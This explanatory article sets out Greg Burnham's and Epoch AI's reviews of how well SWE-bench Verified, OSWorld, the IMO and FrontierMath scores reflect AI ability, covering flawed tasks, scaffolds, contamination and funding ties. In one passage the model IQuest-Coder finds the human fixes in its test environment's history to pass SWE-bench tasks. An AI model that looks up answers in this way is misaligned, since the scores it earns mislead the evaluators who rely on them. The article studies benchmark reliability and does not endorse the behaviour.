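# Greg Burnham and Epoch AI on what AI benchmarks measure

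## Who wrote the analyses and what question they ask of a benchmark

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers and companies use it to compare AI models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers, journalists and officials take the scores as evidence of what the model can do. That evidence is often weaker than it looks. In 2025 and 2026, Greg Burnham and several colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI examined how well scores support conclusions about ability for some of the best-known tests, including SWE-bench Verified (repairing bugs in software), OSWorld (operating a desktop computer), the International Mathematical Olympiad or IMO (the leading contest for high-school students) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems with short answers, built by Epoch itself).

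### Epoch AI and the authors

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that began work in about 2022. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director described its mission as "improving society's understanding of the trajectory of AI". Alongside formal reports and papers, it publishes a weekly newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, for shorter and more opinionated pieces. These present their writers' own views, which Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse, so "Burnham argues" is usually a more accurate way to cite one of his posts than "Epoch found".

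Burnham is a senior researcher at Epoch, according to its staff list, *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, and by May 2026 he led its benchmarking team, according to the notes to the podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*. He had also kept a personal blog on how language models handle competition mathematics, and he used some of its problems in his work for Epoch. He builds tests as well as reviewing them, and he sees every problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch's collection of unsolved research questions. On the podcast he was the optimist, speaking of "a golden age of benchmarking" because there is more to test in more capable models.

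The main pieces, in rough order of publication, are these:

- *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025): report, 13 June 2025, by Florian Brand and Jean-Stanislas Denain.
- *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*: newsletter post, shortly before the July 2025 contest, by Burnham.
- *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*: evaluation for the developer xAI, late July or early August 2025, by Burnham.
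- *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025): newsletter post, 7 August 2025, by Burnham.
- *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*: report for Google, 9 October 2025, by Burnham.
- *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025): newsletter post, 17 October 2025, by Burnham.
- *What does OSWorld tell us about AI's ability to use computers?*: report, 30 October 2025, by Brand and Burnham.
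- *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*: post, late 2025, probably by Burnham.
- *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026): report, 13 February 2026, by Brand and Burnham.
- *RIP classic reasoning benchmarks. What's next?*: newsletter post, 5 May 2026, by Burnham.
- *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*: newsletter post, 14 August 2026, by Burnham.

Brand and Denain, not Burnham, wrote the SWE-bench Verified review. Brand was a doctoral student at Trier University at the time. Epoch AI's *Publications* page credits Brand and Burnham with the OSWorld review, and its *AI in math* page credits Burnham alone with the "RIP" post. Burnham probably also wrote the "Claudiness" post, which is in the first person singular, but that is an inference, so it is safer to attribute the post to Epoch.

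### From tasks to a score

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page, a model submits a few lines of Python code that return its answer to each FrontierMath problem. It gets one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one, and its score is the share of points won. SWE-bench Verified runs software tests on the model's repaired code instead of using an answer key. OSWorld's grading code checks the state of the computer after the model has finished, not the steps the model took. At the olympiad, human experts mark each written proof out of seven. Each of these procedures produces a total that doesn't show which tasks the model passed.

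To illustrate the usual problems, suppose a firm publishes Ledger-20, a benchmark of twenty tasks for AI bookkeepers. In each task, the model gets a folder of receipts from a small shop and has to work out the month's total spending. A script compares the model's figure with an answer key. A model that gets fourteen right scores 70%.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. Every receipt in Ledger-20 is typed, legible and in one currency. A full score would be good evidence that a model can read clean figures and add them up, but poor evidence that it can "do the books", because bookkeepers also chase missing invoices and decide which account an odd purchase belongs in.

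A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer be used to distinguish them. If three models get 19, 19 and 20 on Ledger-20, their ranking depends on a single folder of receipts. On the Epoch podcast, Burnham argued that a benchmark is useful even if models score 100% on it the day it is released, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number.

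The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, prompts and limits while it works on a task. A model might get 17 of the 20 totals right with a calculator and a tool for opening receipts one by one, but only 11 if it has to answer at once from a single long prompt. Changing the limits alone can also change a score. In a footnote to his FrontierMath post, Burnham reports that GPT-5's score rose from 25% to 29% when he let it process ten times as much text. Some of that gain was probably luck, since the model had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of problems.

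Contamination occurs when a benchmark's tasks or answers appear in a model's training data. If the firm put Ledger-20 and its key on a public website, a later model might return 1,284.50 for the March folder without adding up the receipts. The score alone would not show whether the model had memorised the answer or calculated it, but a test on receipts with new figures could. The other defence is to keep the tasks private, and Epoch has published only twelve FrontierMath problems.

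The error rate is the share of tasks that are wrong, ambiguous or impossible to pass as graded. Suppose the Ledger-20 answer key has an error in one sum, and another task leaves unclear whether the total should include sales tax. The error rate is then 2 in 20, or 10%. A careful human would score 90% or 95%, depending on their guess about the tax. A model that scores 100% has reproduced the error in the key, which suggests contamination more than skill.

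### What a near-perfect score would show

Most of the Epoch pieces begin with the tasks. For the Epoch AI review of OSWorld, one author inspected and categorised all 361 tasks, noting among other things which had serious errors and which a model could finish by typing commands, without the graphical interface. The other author gave a second opinion on a random sample, and most of the percentages in the review are based on how often the two agreed. Brand and Denain found the tasks that none of the top five submissions to SWE-bench Verified had solved, and read 40 of them to see whether the failures came from the model or the task.

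Burnham analyzed the 2025 mathematics olympiad in two ways. His "outside" view drew on an expert's difficulty ratings and the record of earlier AI systems. For his "inside" view, he read the problems and the AI proofs one by one. For the evaluations of Grok 4 and Deep Think, Epoch also asked two professional mathematicians per model to try the system and comment.

The writers then ask the main question of the series: if a model scored close to 100%, what could anyone fairly claim about it? Their answers are all narrower than the names of the tests suggest. Brand and Denain answer that the model could fix small to medium issues in Python code on its own. For OSWorld, Epoch AI's answer is that the model could carry out simple, realistic tasks on a Linux computer with popular open-source programs. Brand and Burnham expect progress on three tests of paid digital work to correlate with real usefulness,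 but they deny that high scores would mean end-to-end automation of a profession.

It helps to decide what a benchmark measures before seeing the results, because once a model has scored 95%, its admirers and critics have reason to exaggerate or play down what the test measures. Burnham did this most fully in his olympiad preview, where he wrote down before the contest what each result would mean and how likely he thought it was. He gave AlphaProof, Google's specialised system for writing formal proofs, a 70% chance of a gold medal but only a 5% chance of impressing anyone with its creativity. He therefore expected a gold medal, and had said in advance that he might learn nothing from it.

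If one model scores 68% on OSWorld and another 62%, the first may be better at using a computer. The two may also have taken slightly different tests, because OSWorld's maintainers have revised its instructions over time. Or the first model may have written scripts where a person would click, or guessed better at what a vague instruction meant. You can only tell these explanations apart by examining the individual tasks and outputs.

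xAI had advertised higher scores on two school contests for a version of Grok 4 that could run Python code. In his evaluation of the model, Burnham told readers to disregard those scores because contestants are meant to solve the problems by hand. One problem is to find how many ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. A short program can count the triples without the number theory a student would need.

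Leaderboards still have some use. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch, pointed out on the podcast that people want a quick comparison whenever a new model appears. A ranking may be enough for someone choosing a coding assistant, but it is much weaker evidence of what AI can now do.

But close reading depends on the reader's judgement and can miss many errors. The two OSWorld reviewers disagreed about whether an instruction to "align" a text box was fatally ambiguous or just loosely worded. Epoch first estimated that 7% of FrontierMath problems were faulty, then in June 2026 released an update that, by its own count, addressed errors in 42% of them. Experts had vetted those problems before publication, so a couple of careful readers reviewing someone else's benchmark should not expect to catch everything. Some of the pieces also use other methods. The "Claudiness" post is a statistical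 study of scores across many benchmarks, and the October 2025 FrontierMath post is mostly a count of which problems models solve over repeated runs.

### Who paid for what

Epoch has financial ties to several of the companies whose models it tests. The most consequential is with OpenAI, which commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch may evaluate any company's models on these problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers. By October 2025, according to the Deep Think report, OpenAI had the solutions to 247 of the 300 problems in the three lower tiers and to 30 of the 50 in the hardest tier. Most other developers had only the twelve public samples.

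Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 but did not name OpenAI as its backer until around the time OpenAI unveiled its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on it. By Epoch's account, earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that an Epoch contractor then complained publicly that contributing mathematicians had not been told about OpenAI's backing, and that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. However, Epoch acknowledged in its clarification that although the contract required OpenAI's permission for a public announcement, Epoch had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying.

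Contamination could make scores misleading to compare, because OpenAI could in principle train on problems its rivals have never seen. Nothing in these documents shows that it did. The problems whose solutions OpenAI lacks offer a check, since a model that had learned the answers should do worse on them than on the rest. But the lower tiers have only 53 such problems, and with a score near 30%, chance alone moves the result by about six percentage points either way, so a modest advantage could easily go unnoticed.

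The other ties are smaller. OpenAI supplied the credits for the GPT-5 runs in the October 2025 FrontierMath post. xAI paid for the Grok 4 evaluation and Google commissioned the one of Deep Think, but Epoch kept editorial control of both. Google DeepMind also funded Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, and its researchers worked on it. Epoch's combined score for AI models is based on that work. Epoch offers evaluation to developers as a service, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. But Burnham called some of xAI's performance charts misleading in the evaluation xAI had paid for. Epoch's own interest is perhaps harder to discount. When Burnham writes about FrontierMath, he is assessing a test that his employer built and has good reason to want people to trust.

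## What SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld test

Epoch did not build SWE-bench Verified or OSWorld, so its reviewers had less reason to defend them than they had with FrontierMath. SWE-bench came out in 2023. OpenAI published the Verified subset in August 2024, with the 500 tasks left after 93 software developers screened about 1,700 for unclear descriptions and unfair tests.

### One task, from bug report to grade

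OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces one of the simplest tasks, which comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites in the programming language Python. Django accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break because it checked them against a pattern ending in a dollar sign, which in Python matches at the end of the text and also just before a final line break. A user reported the problem as an "issue" on GitHub, the website where the project keeps its code, and suggested ending the pattern with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the text. The fix that Django's maintainers merged into the official code replaced the dollar sign with `\Z` in two places.

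Each SWE-bench task starts with the code as it stood before the fix. The model gets this code and the text of the issue, and has to produce a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code. It doesn't get the human fix (the "gold patch") or the tests.

The grading software then applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests. The Fail-to-Pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Here, such a test would submit a username with a line break at the end and check that Django rejects it. The Pass-to-Pass tests already pass on the old code and should still pass after the patch, showing that Django still accepts ordinary usernames. The model gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

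### Mostly small repairs to well-known code

Like the username bug, most of the others are small. Brand and Denain report that the developers who screened the tasks thought an engineer who knew the code could finish 39% of them within 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour. They estimated that only three of the 500 would take more than four hours. The human fixes change an average of five lines for the 15-minute tasks and 14 lines for those that take up to an hour.

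The time estimates may be too low. The research organisation METR had engineers complete four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and it is unclear how well those engineers knew the code.

Researchers at Amazon classified 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as requests for new features and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Much of this results from the selection process. SWE-bench's builders kept only fixes that came with changes to the tests, which favours small, isolated bugs. The screeners then removed vague issues, including some that an engineer with more context could have solved.

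All the tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Django supplies nearly half of them, and the five largest projects supply over 80%. Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Developers train models on public code, so the training data probably includes these projects, and perhaps the fixes too. Brand and Denain therefore rated the risk of contamination as high, and warned that models might do worse on a company's private code of similar complexity. They still thought engineers could leave small and medium repairs to a model with a near-perfect score, and spend their time designing systems and building new features, which the benchmark barely covers.

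Aleithan and colleagues had criticised SWE-bench for "solution leak" because some issues, including the Django report, contain a suggested fix. Brand and Denain disagreed, arguing that many projects ask for a suggested fix in their issue forms, so working from such a hint is a normal part of the job. That is a good reply to the charge that the tasks are unrealistic, but they may still be too easy, since a model could pass the username task by copying `\Z` into two lines.

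### How much the scaffold adds

A scaffold for this benchmark might give the model a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, a search tool and an editor that catches syntax errors. Some scaffolds also generate several patches and pick one. Brand and Denain collected scores for the same model under different scaffolds:

| Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 70.2% (custom scaffold) |
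| GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-Agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% (Epoch's own run) | 57.6% (Agentless, reported by DeepSeek) |

They concluded that scaffolds matter as much as models, which is more than these figures support. GPT-4o's higher score is still 29 points below Claude's lower one, so a good scaffold did not make up for a much weaker model. But a better scaffold could easily reverse the order of two models a few points apart, and leaderboard readers usually care about gaps of that size. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the choice of scaffold also affected newer models' scores, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model.

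Epoch's own scores have changed for the same reason. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI substantially upgraded its scaffold, test environments and text limits in February 2026. It then reran key models, and they scored significantly higher. Epoch's main graph now leaves out the older results, because a line through both sets would show progress that came from the upgrade.

A badly prepared test environment can also contain the answers. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. Its test environment contained the projects' full version history, including later changes, and the model had looked up the human fixes there. Epoch deletes the later history before each run and blocks internet access.

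### How many tasks are broken

Brand and Denain put the error rate at 5–10%. They judged 14 of the 40 unsolved tasks they read, or 35%, to be invalid. If the same share holds for all 85 tasks that defeated the top five submissions, about 30 tasks are bad, or 6% of the benchmark. They got the upper figure of 10% by also applying the 35% rate to tasks that only one or two of the five submissions solved. Neither figure includes errors in tasks that three or more submissions solved.

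OpenAI's February 2026 audit found many more. It covered 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, concerns diagrams that ignore certain labels in the code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a model that fixes the diagrams but gives its function another name will fail. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, a fix to the mathematics library SymPy resolved three issues,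 and the tests checked all three, but the model received the text of only one.

The 59.4% isn't directly comparable to Epoch's 5–10%, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed. OpenAI found faults in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, and the 362 tasks it did not audit may also have faults.

That is still well above Epoch's estimate, and the choice of tasks explains little of the difference. Epoch's upper figure of 10% means 50 bad tasks. If those were 35% of the hard tasks, there were about 143 hard tasks, close to the 138 in OpenAI's pool. The two teams differed mainly in how many hard tasks they judged to be faulty.

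Their stated criteria would suggest the opposite result. Brand and Denain were deliberately strict, and rejected one task because its issue mentioned negative hours while its tests also covered negative minutes. OpenAI counted only faults that made a task extremely difficult or impossible. The number of reviewers probably mattered more than the criteria. Six engineers are more likely than two researchers to notice a function name that appears only in the tests, but they are also more likely to raise doubtful objections, some of which the second team should have caught.

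Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, got lower numbers with an AI auditor. It used only the task files and found major faults in 21 of the 500 tasks and minor ones in 36. A major fault is a gap that expertise can't fill, while a minor one would cause problems for some competent developers. The auditor independently flagged both the Pylint and the SymPy task as having major faults.

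When it could also read records of models' attempts, it generally found more. Human reviewers checked 25 of its major findings on SWE-bench Verified from those records and fully agreed with 92%. So most of what it reports is right, but the check doesn't measure how much it misses. Average scores rose by 9.9% when Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks. Removing any tasks that models often fail would raise the average, so the rise doesn't prove that the flagged tasks were faulty.

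### How models pass tasks that look impossible

If all 82 tasks that OpenAI faulted were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The best score was 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit. By June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had reached 95.5%, according to R&D World (2026). It must have passed about 60 of the 82 tasks even if all its failures were among them.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One explanation is that the model relied on memory. In one task, the tests required a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the task description does not clearly ask for. The model mentioned the setting in its written reasoning and correctly placed it around Django 4.1.

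OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details they could only have learned in training. All three reproduced parts of the descriptions or fixes for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the username task's description and the corrected pattern, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID number.

This proves contamination on particular tasks. OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, or how many points this added to its score. Its broader claim, that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, is plausible but goes beyond the evidence it released.

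Anthropic has argued that memory does not explain its gains. *SWE-bench*, an online summary of its report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic checked. A Claude model estimated the probability that each patch came from memory, looking for copied code and distinctive comments and ignoring overlap that any competent solver would produce. According to *Section 6* of the same summary, the gains held up however strictly Anthropic excluded suspicious patches, which makes wholesale copying an unlikely explanation. But on a task with unfair tests, remembering a single name, such as `edit_only`, can be enough to pass, and the check would probably miss a model that did this and wrote the rest itself.

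A model may also guess well. One Hacker News commenter suggested that Claude is good at predicting the names a project's own developers would choose. That skill is useful to a programmer, but it isn't what people generally take the benchmark to measure. If the commenter is right, some of OpenAI's "impossible" tasks can be solved, though they are still unfair.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. Epoch's page now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but still quotes the 5–10% error rate, which is hard to defend after OpenAI's audit.

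### Would maintainers accept the patches?

Tests can also be too lenient and pass a patch that is wrong, incomplete or badly written. In March 2026 METR published a study of how often this matters. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. For the main comparison, METR used only patches that had passed the tests.

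Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR used that figure as the standard, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the automated scores were still about 24 points higher than the maintainers' on average, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the automated tests. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or did not fix the bug. Others worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

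METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of doing better. Each model had one attempt, while human contributors usually get comments and revise their work, and better prompting might fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be smaller for the models of late 2026. METR also found signs that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than test scores, but this result was weak and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that were the best of their time.

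In a side result from METR, maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. This seems to contradict OpenAI, but the two samples differ. METR pooled failures from several models, including weaker ones whose patches often deserved to fail. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests should be much more common. METR's count also misses tasks that have an unfair test but received a bad patch.

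### OSWorld: several skills in one score

In OSWorld, a model gets an instruction, such as to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation, and a computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The model controls the mouse and keyboard by writing short Python scripts. Most tasks are easy for a person. The median task takes six actions, such as clicks and text entries, and only 12% need more than 20.

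Epoch AI found that a model can often complete OSWorld tasks without clicking through windows and menus. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, the window for typed commands. In another 30%, commands and Python scripts can replace much of the clicking. One task is to fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A model can get full credit by changing the file with a short script instead of using the spreadsheet program as a person would. Models with tools for running code score considerably higher on the official leaderboard than those limited to the screen.

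Many tasks also depend on guessing what the instruction means. In the text-box task that divided Epoch's two reviewers, the model has to align "the first textbox" right on slide 3, centre on slide 4 and left on slide 5. This could mean moving the box across the slide or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, several text boxes form a single group, so "the first textbox" might be the whole group or only the top box. To pass the grading code, the model has to align the text in the top box without moving anything. A model can therefore fail by picking another reading, even if it could make any of these changes in seconds.

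People completed 72% of the tasks in the original version of the test, and Epoch took this to suggest that ambiguity affects at most 28%. But people often guess correctly what an ambiguous task requires, and those tasks count among the 72%. Ambiguity therefore caused people to fail at most 28% of the tasks, though more than 28% could be ambiguous.

By Epoch's count, about 10% of OSWorld's tasks have serious errors. In one, the answer key gives a median price of 24.93 where the reviewers calculated 25.27. In another, the user wants rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the grading code also requires a pickup time of noon, which the instruction doesn't mention. Some checks are too loose. A model told to zoom out "a little" on a spreadsheet passes even if it makes the text too small to read.

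Wang and colleagues' AI auditor reported major faults in 60 of 369 OSWorld tasks, or 16%. When people checked a sample of its major findings across 12 benchmarks, they fully agreed with 73%. If that rate holds for OSWorld, about 44 tasks, or 12%, have major faults. That is close to Epoch's figure, so a careful reading by two people seems to have been roughly accurate for this benchmark.

The test also changes over time. Its maintainers revised most of the instructions in July 2025 and had changed another 10% by Epoch's review that October. Corrections make the benchmark fairer, but they can raise a model's score even when the model hasn't changed. About 10% of the tasks also depend on live websites. One is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for the following weekend. Its grading code checks for particular elements of TripAdvisor's page, so a redesign of the site could make the task impossible.

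The best scores on OSWorld had risen from under 10% to almost 70% by October 2025, and Epoch accepts that much of this was real improvement in using computers. Small differences between current models are much harder to interpret. In the June 2026 scores that R&D World collected, four Anthropic models scored between 83.4% and 85.4%, a difference of about seven tasks. Far more tasks than that have serious errors.

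## Whether higher maths scores show new ability or better reliability

Even on a fixed test with no faulty tasks, scores can rise for two reasons. A model may reliably solve problems that earlier models solved only in some attempts, or it may solve problems that no model had solved before. Burnham calls the first improved reliability and treats only the second as a real advance in capability.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro was run twice on the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. It solved six in each run and eight distinct problems in total. A successor that solved those eight every time would score 17% instead of 13% through better reliability alone. But GPT-5 Pro also solved one problem in both runs that no other model had solved, which is evidence of new ability.

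### What Burnham expected from the 2025 olympiad

In his preview for Epoch AI, Burnham called medals "a fickle metric". The score needed for gold depends only on how the human contestants do, and people and AI systems find different problems hard. If the problems happen to suit AI and trouble the teenage contestants, gold is easier for an AI system to win.

His main example was the last problem of the 2024 contest, which AlphaProof solved but almost no contestants did. A person would prove a series of general facts about the function, but AlphaProof applied the given property repeatedly until it had a long, tedious case-by-case proof. It failed on two combinatorics problems that could not be solved this way, including one nominally of medium difficulty.

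Burnham gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released the results. He gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, enough for a bronze or silver medal. He gave a 5% chance that a language model would either find a qualitatively creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, usually the hardest of each day.

Google and OpenAI then each announced that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5, which earned 35 of 42 points and just reached the gold threshold. Google's entry was a version of Gemini Deep Think, not AlphaProof, so the 70% forecast can't be scored. Both models solved two more problems than the three in the 60% forecast. The event given a 5% chance happened as worded, because problem 3 was among the five solved.

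The round-up *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Burnham's first reaction. He was "pretty happy" with his predictions but had not expected language models to get this good at proofs so soon. He also noted that over 15% of contestants had solved problem 3, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years. Some readers called his preview prescient, while another quoted the 5% figure back and called the result entirely unexpected.

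Burnham had used "problem 3" as a stand-in for "a hard problem", but the 2025 problem 3 wasn't hard. That explains the miss, but the forecast still has to be scored as written. Burnham judged that the other half of the 5% forecast, a creative solution, did not happen.

### How much the gold medals showed

In August, Epoch AI published Burnham's argument that the contest had revealed little. The difficulty ratings he used were by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team:

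| Problem | Chen's rating | What the AI systems did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Solved it with a lot of algebra where people use one geometric insight |
| 2 | 20 | Ground through a laborious geometry problem |
| 3 | 25 | Took the same direct route as people |
| 4 | 15 | Took the same direct route as people |
| 5 | 15 | Took the same direct route as people |
| 6 | 50 | Did not find the right answer |

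Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 on a comparable US contest, and the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. The five solved problems were therefore easier than ones AI had already solved, and the sixth was far harder. A problem rated about 35 or 40 that called for some creativity would have been much more informative, but the contest didn't have one.

Problem 3 is an example of what Burnham meant by a direct route. It concerns functions f on the positive integers for which f(a) always divides b^a − f(b)^f(a), and asks how large f(n) can get relative to n. Setting both a and b equal to n shows that f(n) divides n^n. Trying prime numbers next gives most of the rest of the solution, and the answer is that f(n) never exceeds 4n. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a publicly available model, also solved this problem at least once in four attempts when the testing group MathArena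 tried it, although each attempt was the best of 32 drafts.

This part of the case is good evidence for reliability over new ability. The ratings are weaker evidence because they measure difficulty for people, and Burnham himself objected to medals because different things are difficult for AI. In 2024 AlphaProof solved the problem rated 40 and failed on one rated 35. Problem 1 of 2025 also fits his view poorly. It was the easiest for people, but no public model solved it in MathArena's test, so the experimental models did something there that earlier ones had not. Burnham guessed that they only needed more thinking time to get around their poor spatial intuition.

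In his post "We didn't learn much from the IMO", he conceded that the medals were some evidence of reliability. Each model could submit only one answer per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. Software can't automatically check a proof written in ordinary language, but mathematicians largely agree on what makes one valid. A model that reliably meets that standard might also be useful in other fields where experts can recognise good work but can't easily write a program to grade it.

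Mathematicians' reactions in the round-up were mixed. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called an AI gold medal "immensely impressive" but no sign that mathematics was solved. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College recalled that he had arrived at Cambridge with a gold medal and been no help to anyone doing research there. Terence Tao warned against comparing results without knowing the conditions. He noted that if six students all attempt a problem and their team leader submits only the best solution, they may look far stronger than any of them would alone.

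### Running the same model 32 times

Pass@N measures the effect that Tao described. It is the share of problems solved at least once when a model is run N times. In October 2025, Burnham ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's three lower tiers, and Epoch AI published the results:

| Runs (N) | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – |
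| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

Lucky guesses are unlikely to inflate these figures, because FrontierMath answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated expressions rather than multiple-choice options. Each time N, the number of runs, doubled, GPT-5's gain shrank by about one point, so Burnham expected the model to level off below 50%, though he allowed that the curve might keep rising very slowly. Some earlier experiments on other benchmarks had found that every doubling adds about the same amount, which would mean that enough runs eventually solve every problem.

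He then pooled all 127 FrontierMath runs Epoch had, from several developers' models. Together, the runs had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. The models mostly solved the same ones. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other system had solved, while ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, solved 14 such problems.

To estimate how high endless reruns could take these models, Burnham started from the 57% and added seven points for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, nearly all of them for ChatGPT Agent. He then added six for all the other models, which brought the total to 70%. Those six points are hardly more than a placeholder, based on his guess that the other models could gain as much from reruns as ChatGPT Agent. He also assumed that none of the extra problems would overlap, so the cap may be too high.

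As a check, Burnham picked ten problems at random from those no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each. It solved none, but this is only limited evidence that it can't solve them. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It will then succeed once in 1,024 tries on average, so 100 tries will miss the solution about 91% of the time. If all ten problems were like this, the experiment would still find no solutions about 38% of the time. Burnham made the same point in a footnote and said he would count such a problem as within reach. The test does make it very unlikely that GPT-5 could solve most of the remaining problems as often as once in a hundred tries.

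### Wrong answer keys

All of this assumes that the answer keys are correct. Burnham allowed for errors in 10% of problems, more than Epoch's original estimate of 7%, and at the time Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June, in which it had fixed 123 problems in the lower tiers and 12 in Tier 4, and removed another 12. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

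If a problem's answer key is wrong, a model can find the right answer on every run and never get a point. A better model may not score higher either. On a pass@N chart, the problem looks the same as one that is too hard for the model.

In the lower tiers, about 43% of problems turned out to be faulty, and 43% had been unsolved in October 2025. The matching percentages don't show that these were the same problems, because a model can pass a faulty problem if, for example, the wording is ambiguous and its answer fits the reading the author had in mind. Burnham's own calculation assumed that models could solve none of the faulty problems. He subtracted the 70% cap and the 10% error allowance from 100% and concluded that 20% of the problems were probably out of reach.

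Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models ranked similarly on the corrected version of the benchmark but that all of them scored higher. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the lower tiers and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch had projected that a model would reach 70% on the lower tiers in the first half of 2026. The projection came true on time, but on a version that was easier to score well on than the one it was made for.

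Burnham had proposed to check, when a model reached 70%, how much of the gain came from problems that no model had solved before. Epoch's corrections to the problems make the result of that check harder to interpret. Fable 5's score of 87% is about 248 of the 285 private problems that remain, and at most 165 of those had been solved by October 2025. So Fable 5 solved at least 83 problems for which no earlier run had received credit. But Epoch had corrected 123 problems, enough to account for all 83. Some of the 83 were probably real advances, and others were probably problems that older models had been getting right all along. Rerunning the 2025 models on the corrected problems would help separate the two.

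FrontierMath has little room left to show progress. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported a score of 98% on Tier 4 and described the tier as saturated.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A model that solves an open problem has done more than become more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. Epoch launched FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026 to look for such cases. By the end of July it had 50 unsolved research problems, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* page explains that a fixed list also makes it possible to count the problems AI tried and failed to solve, which news of AI proofs rarely mentions.

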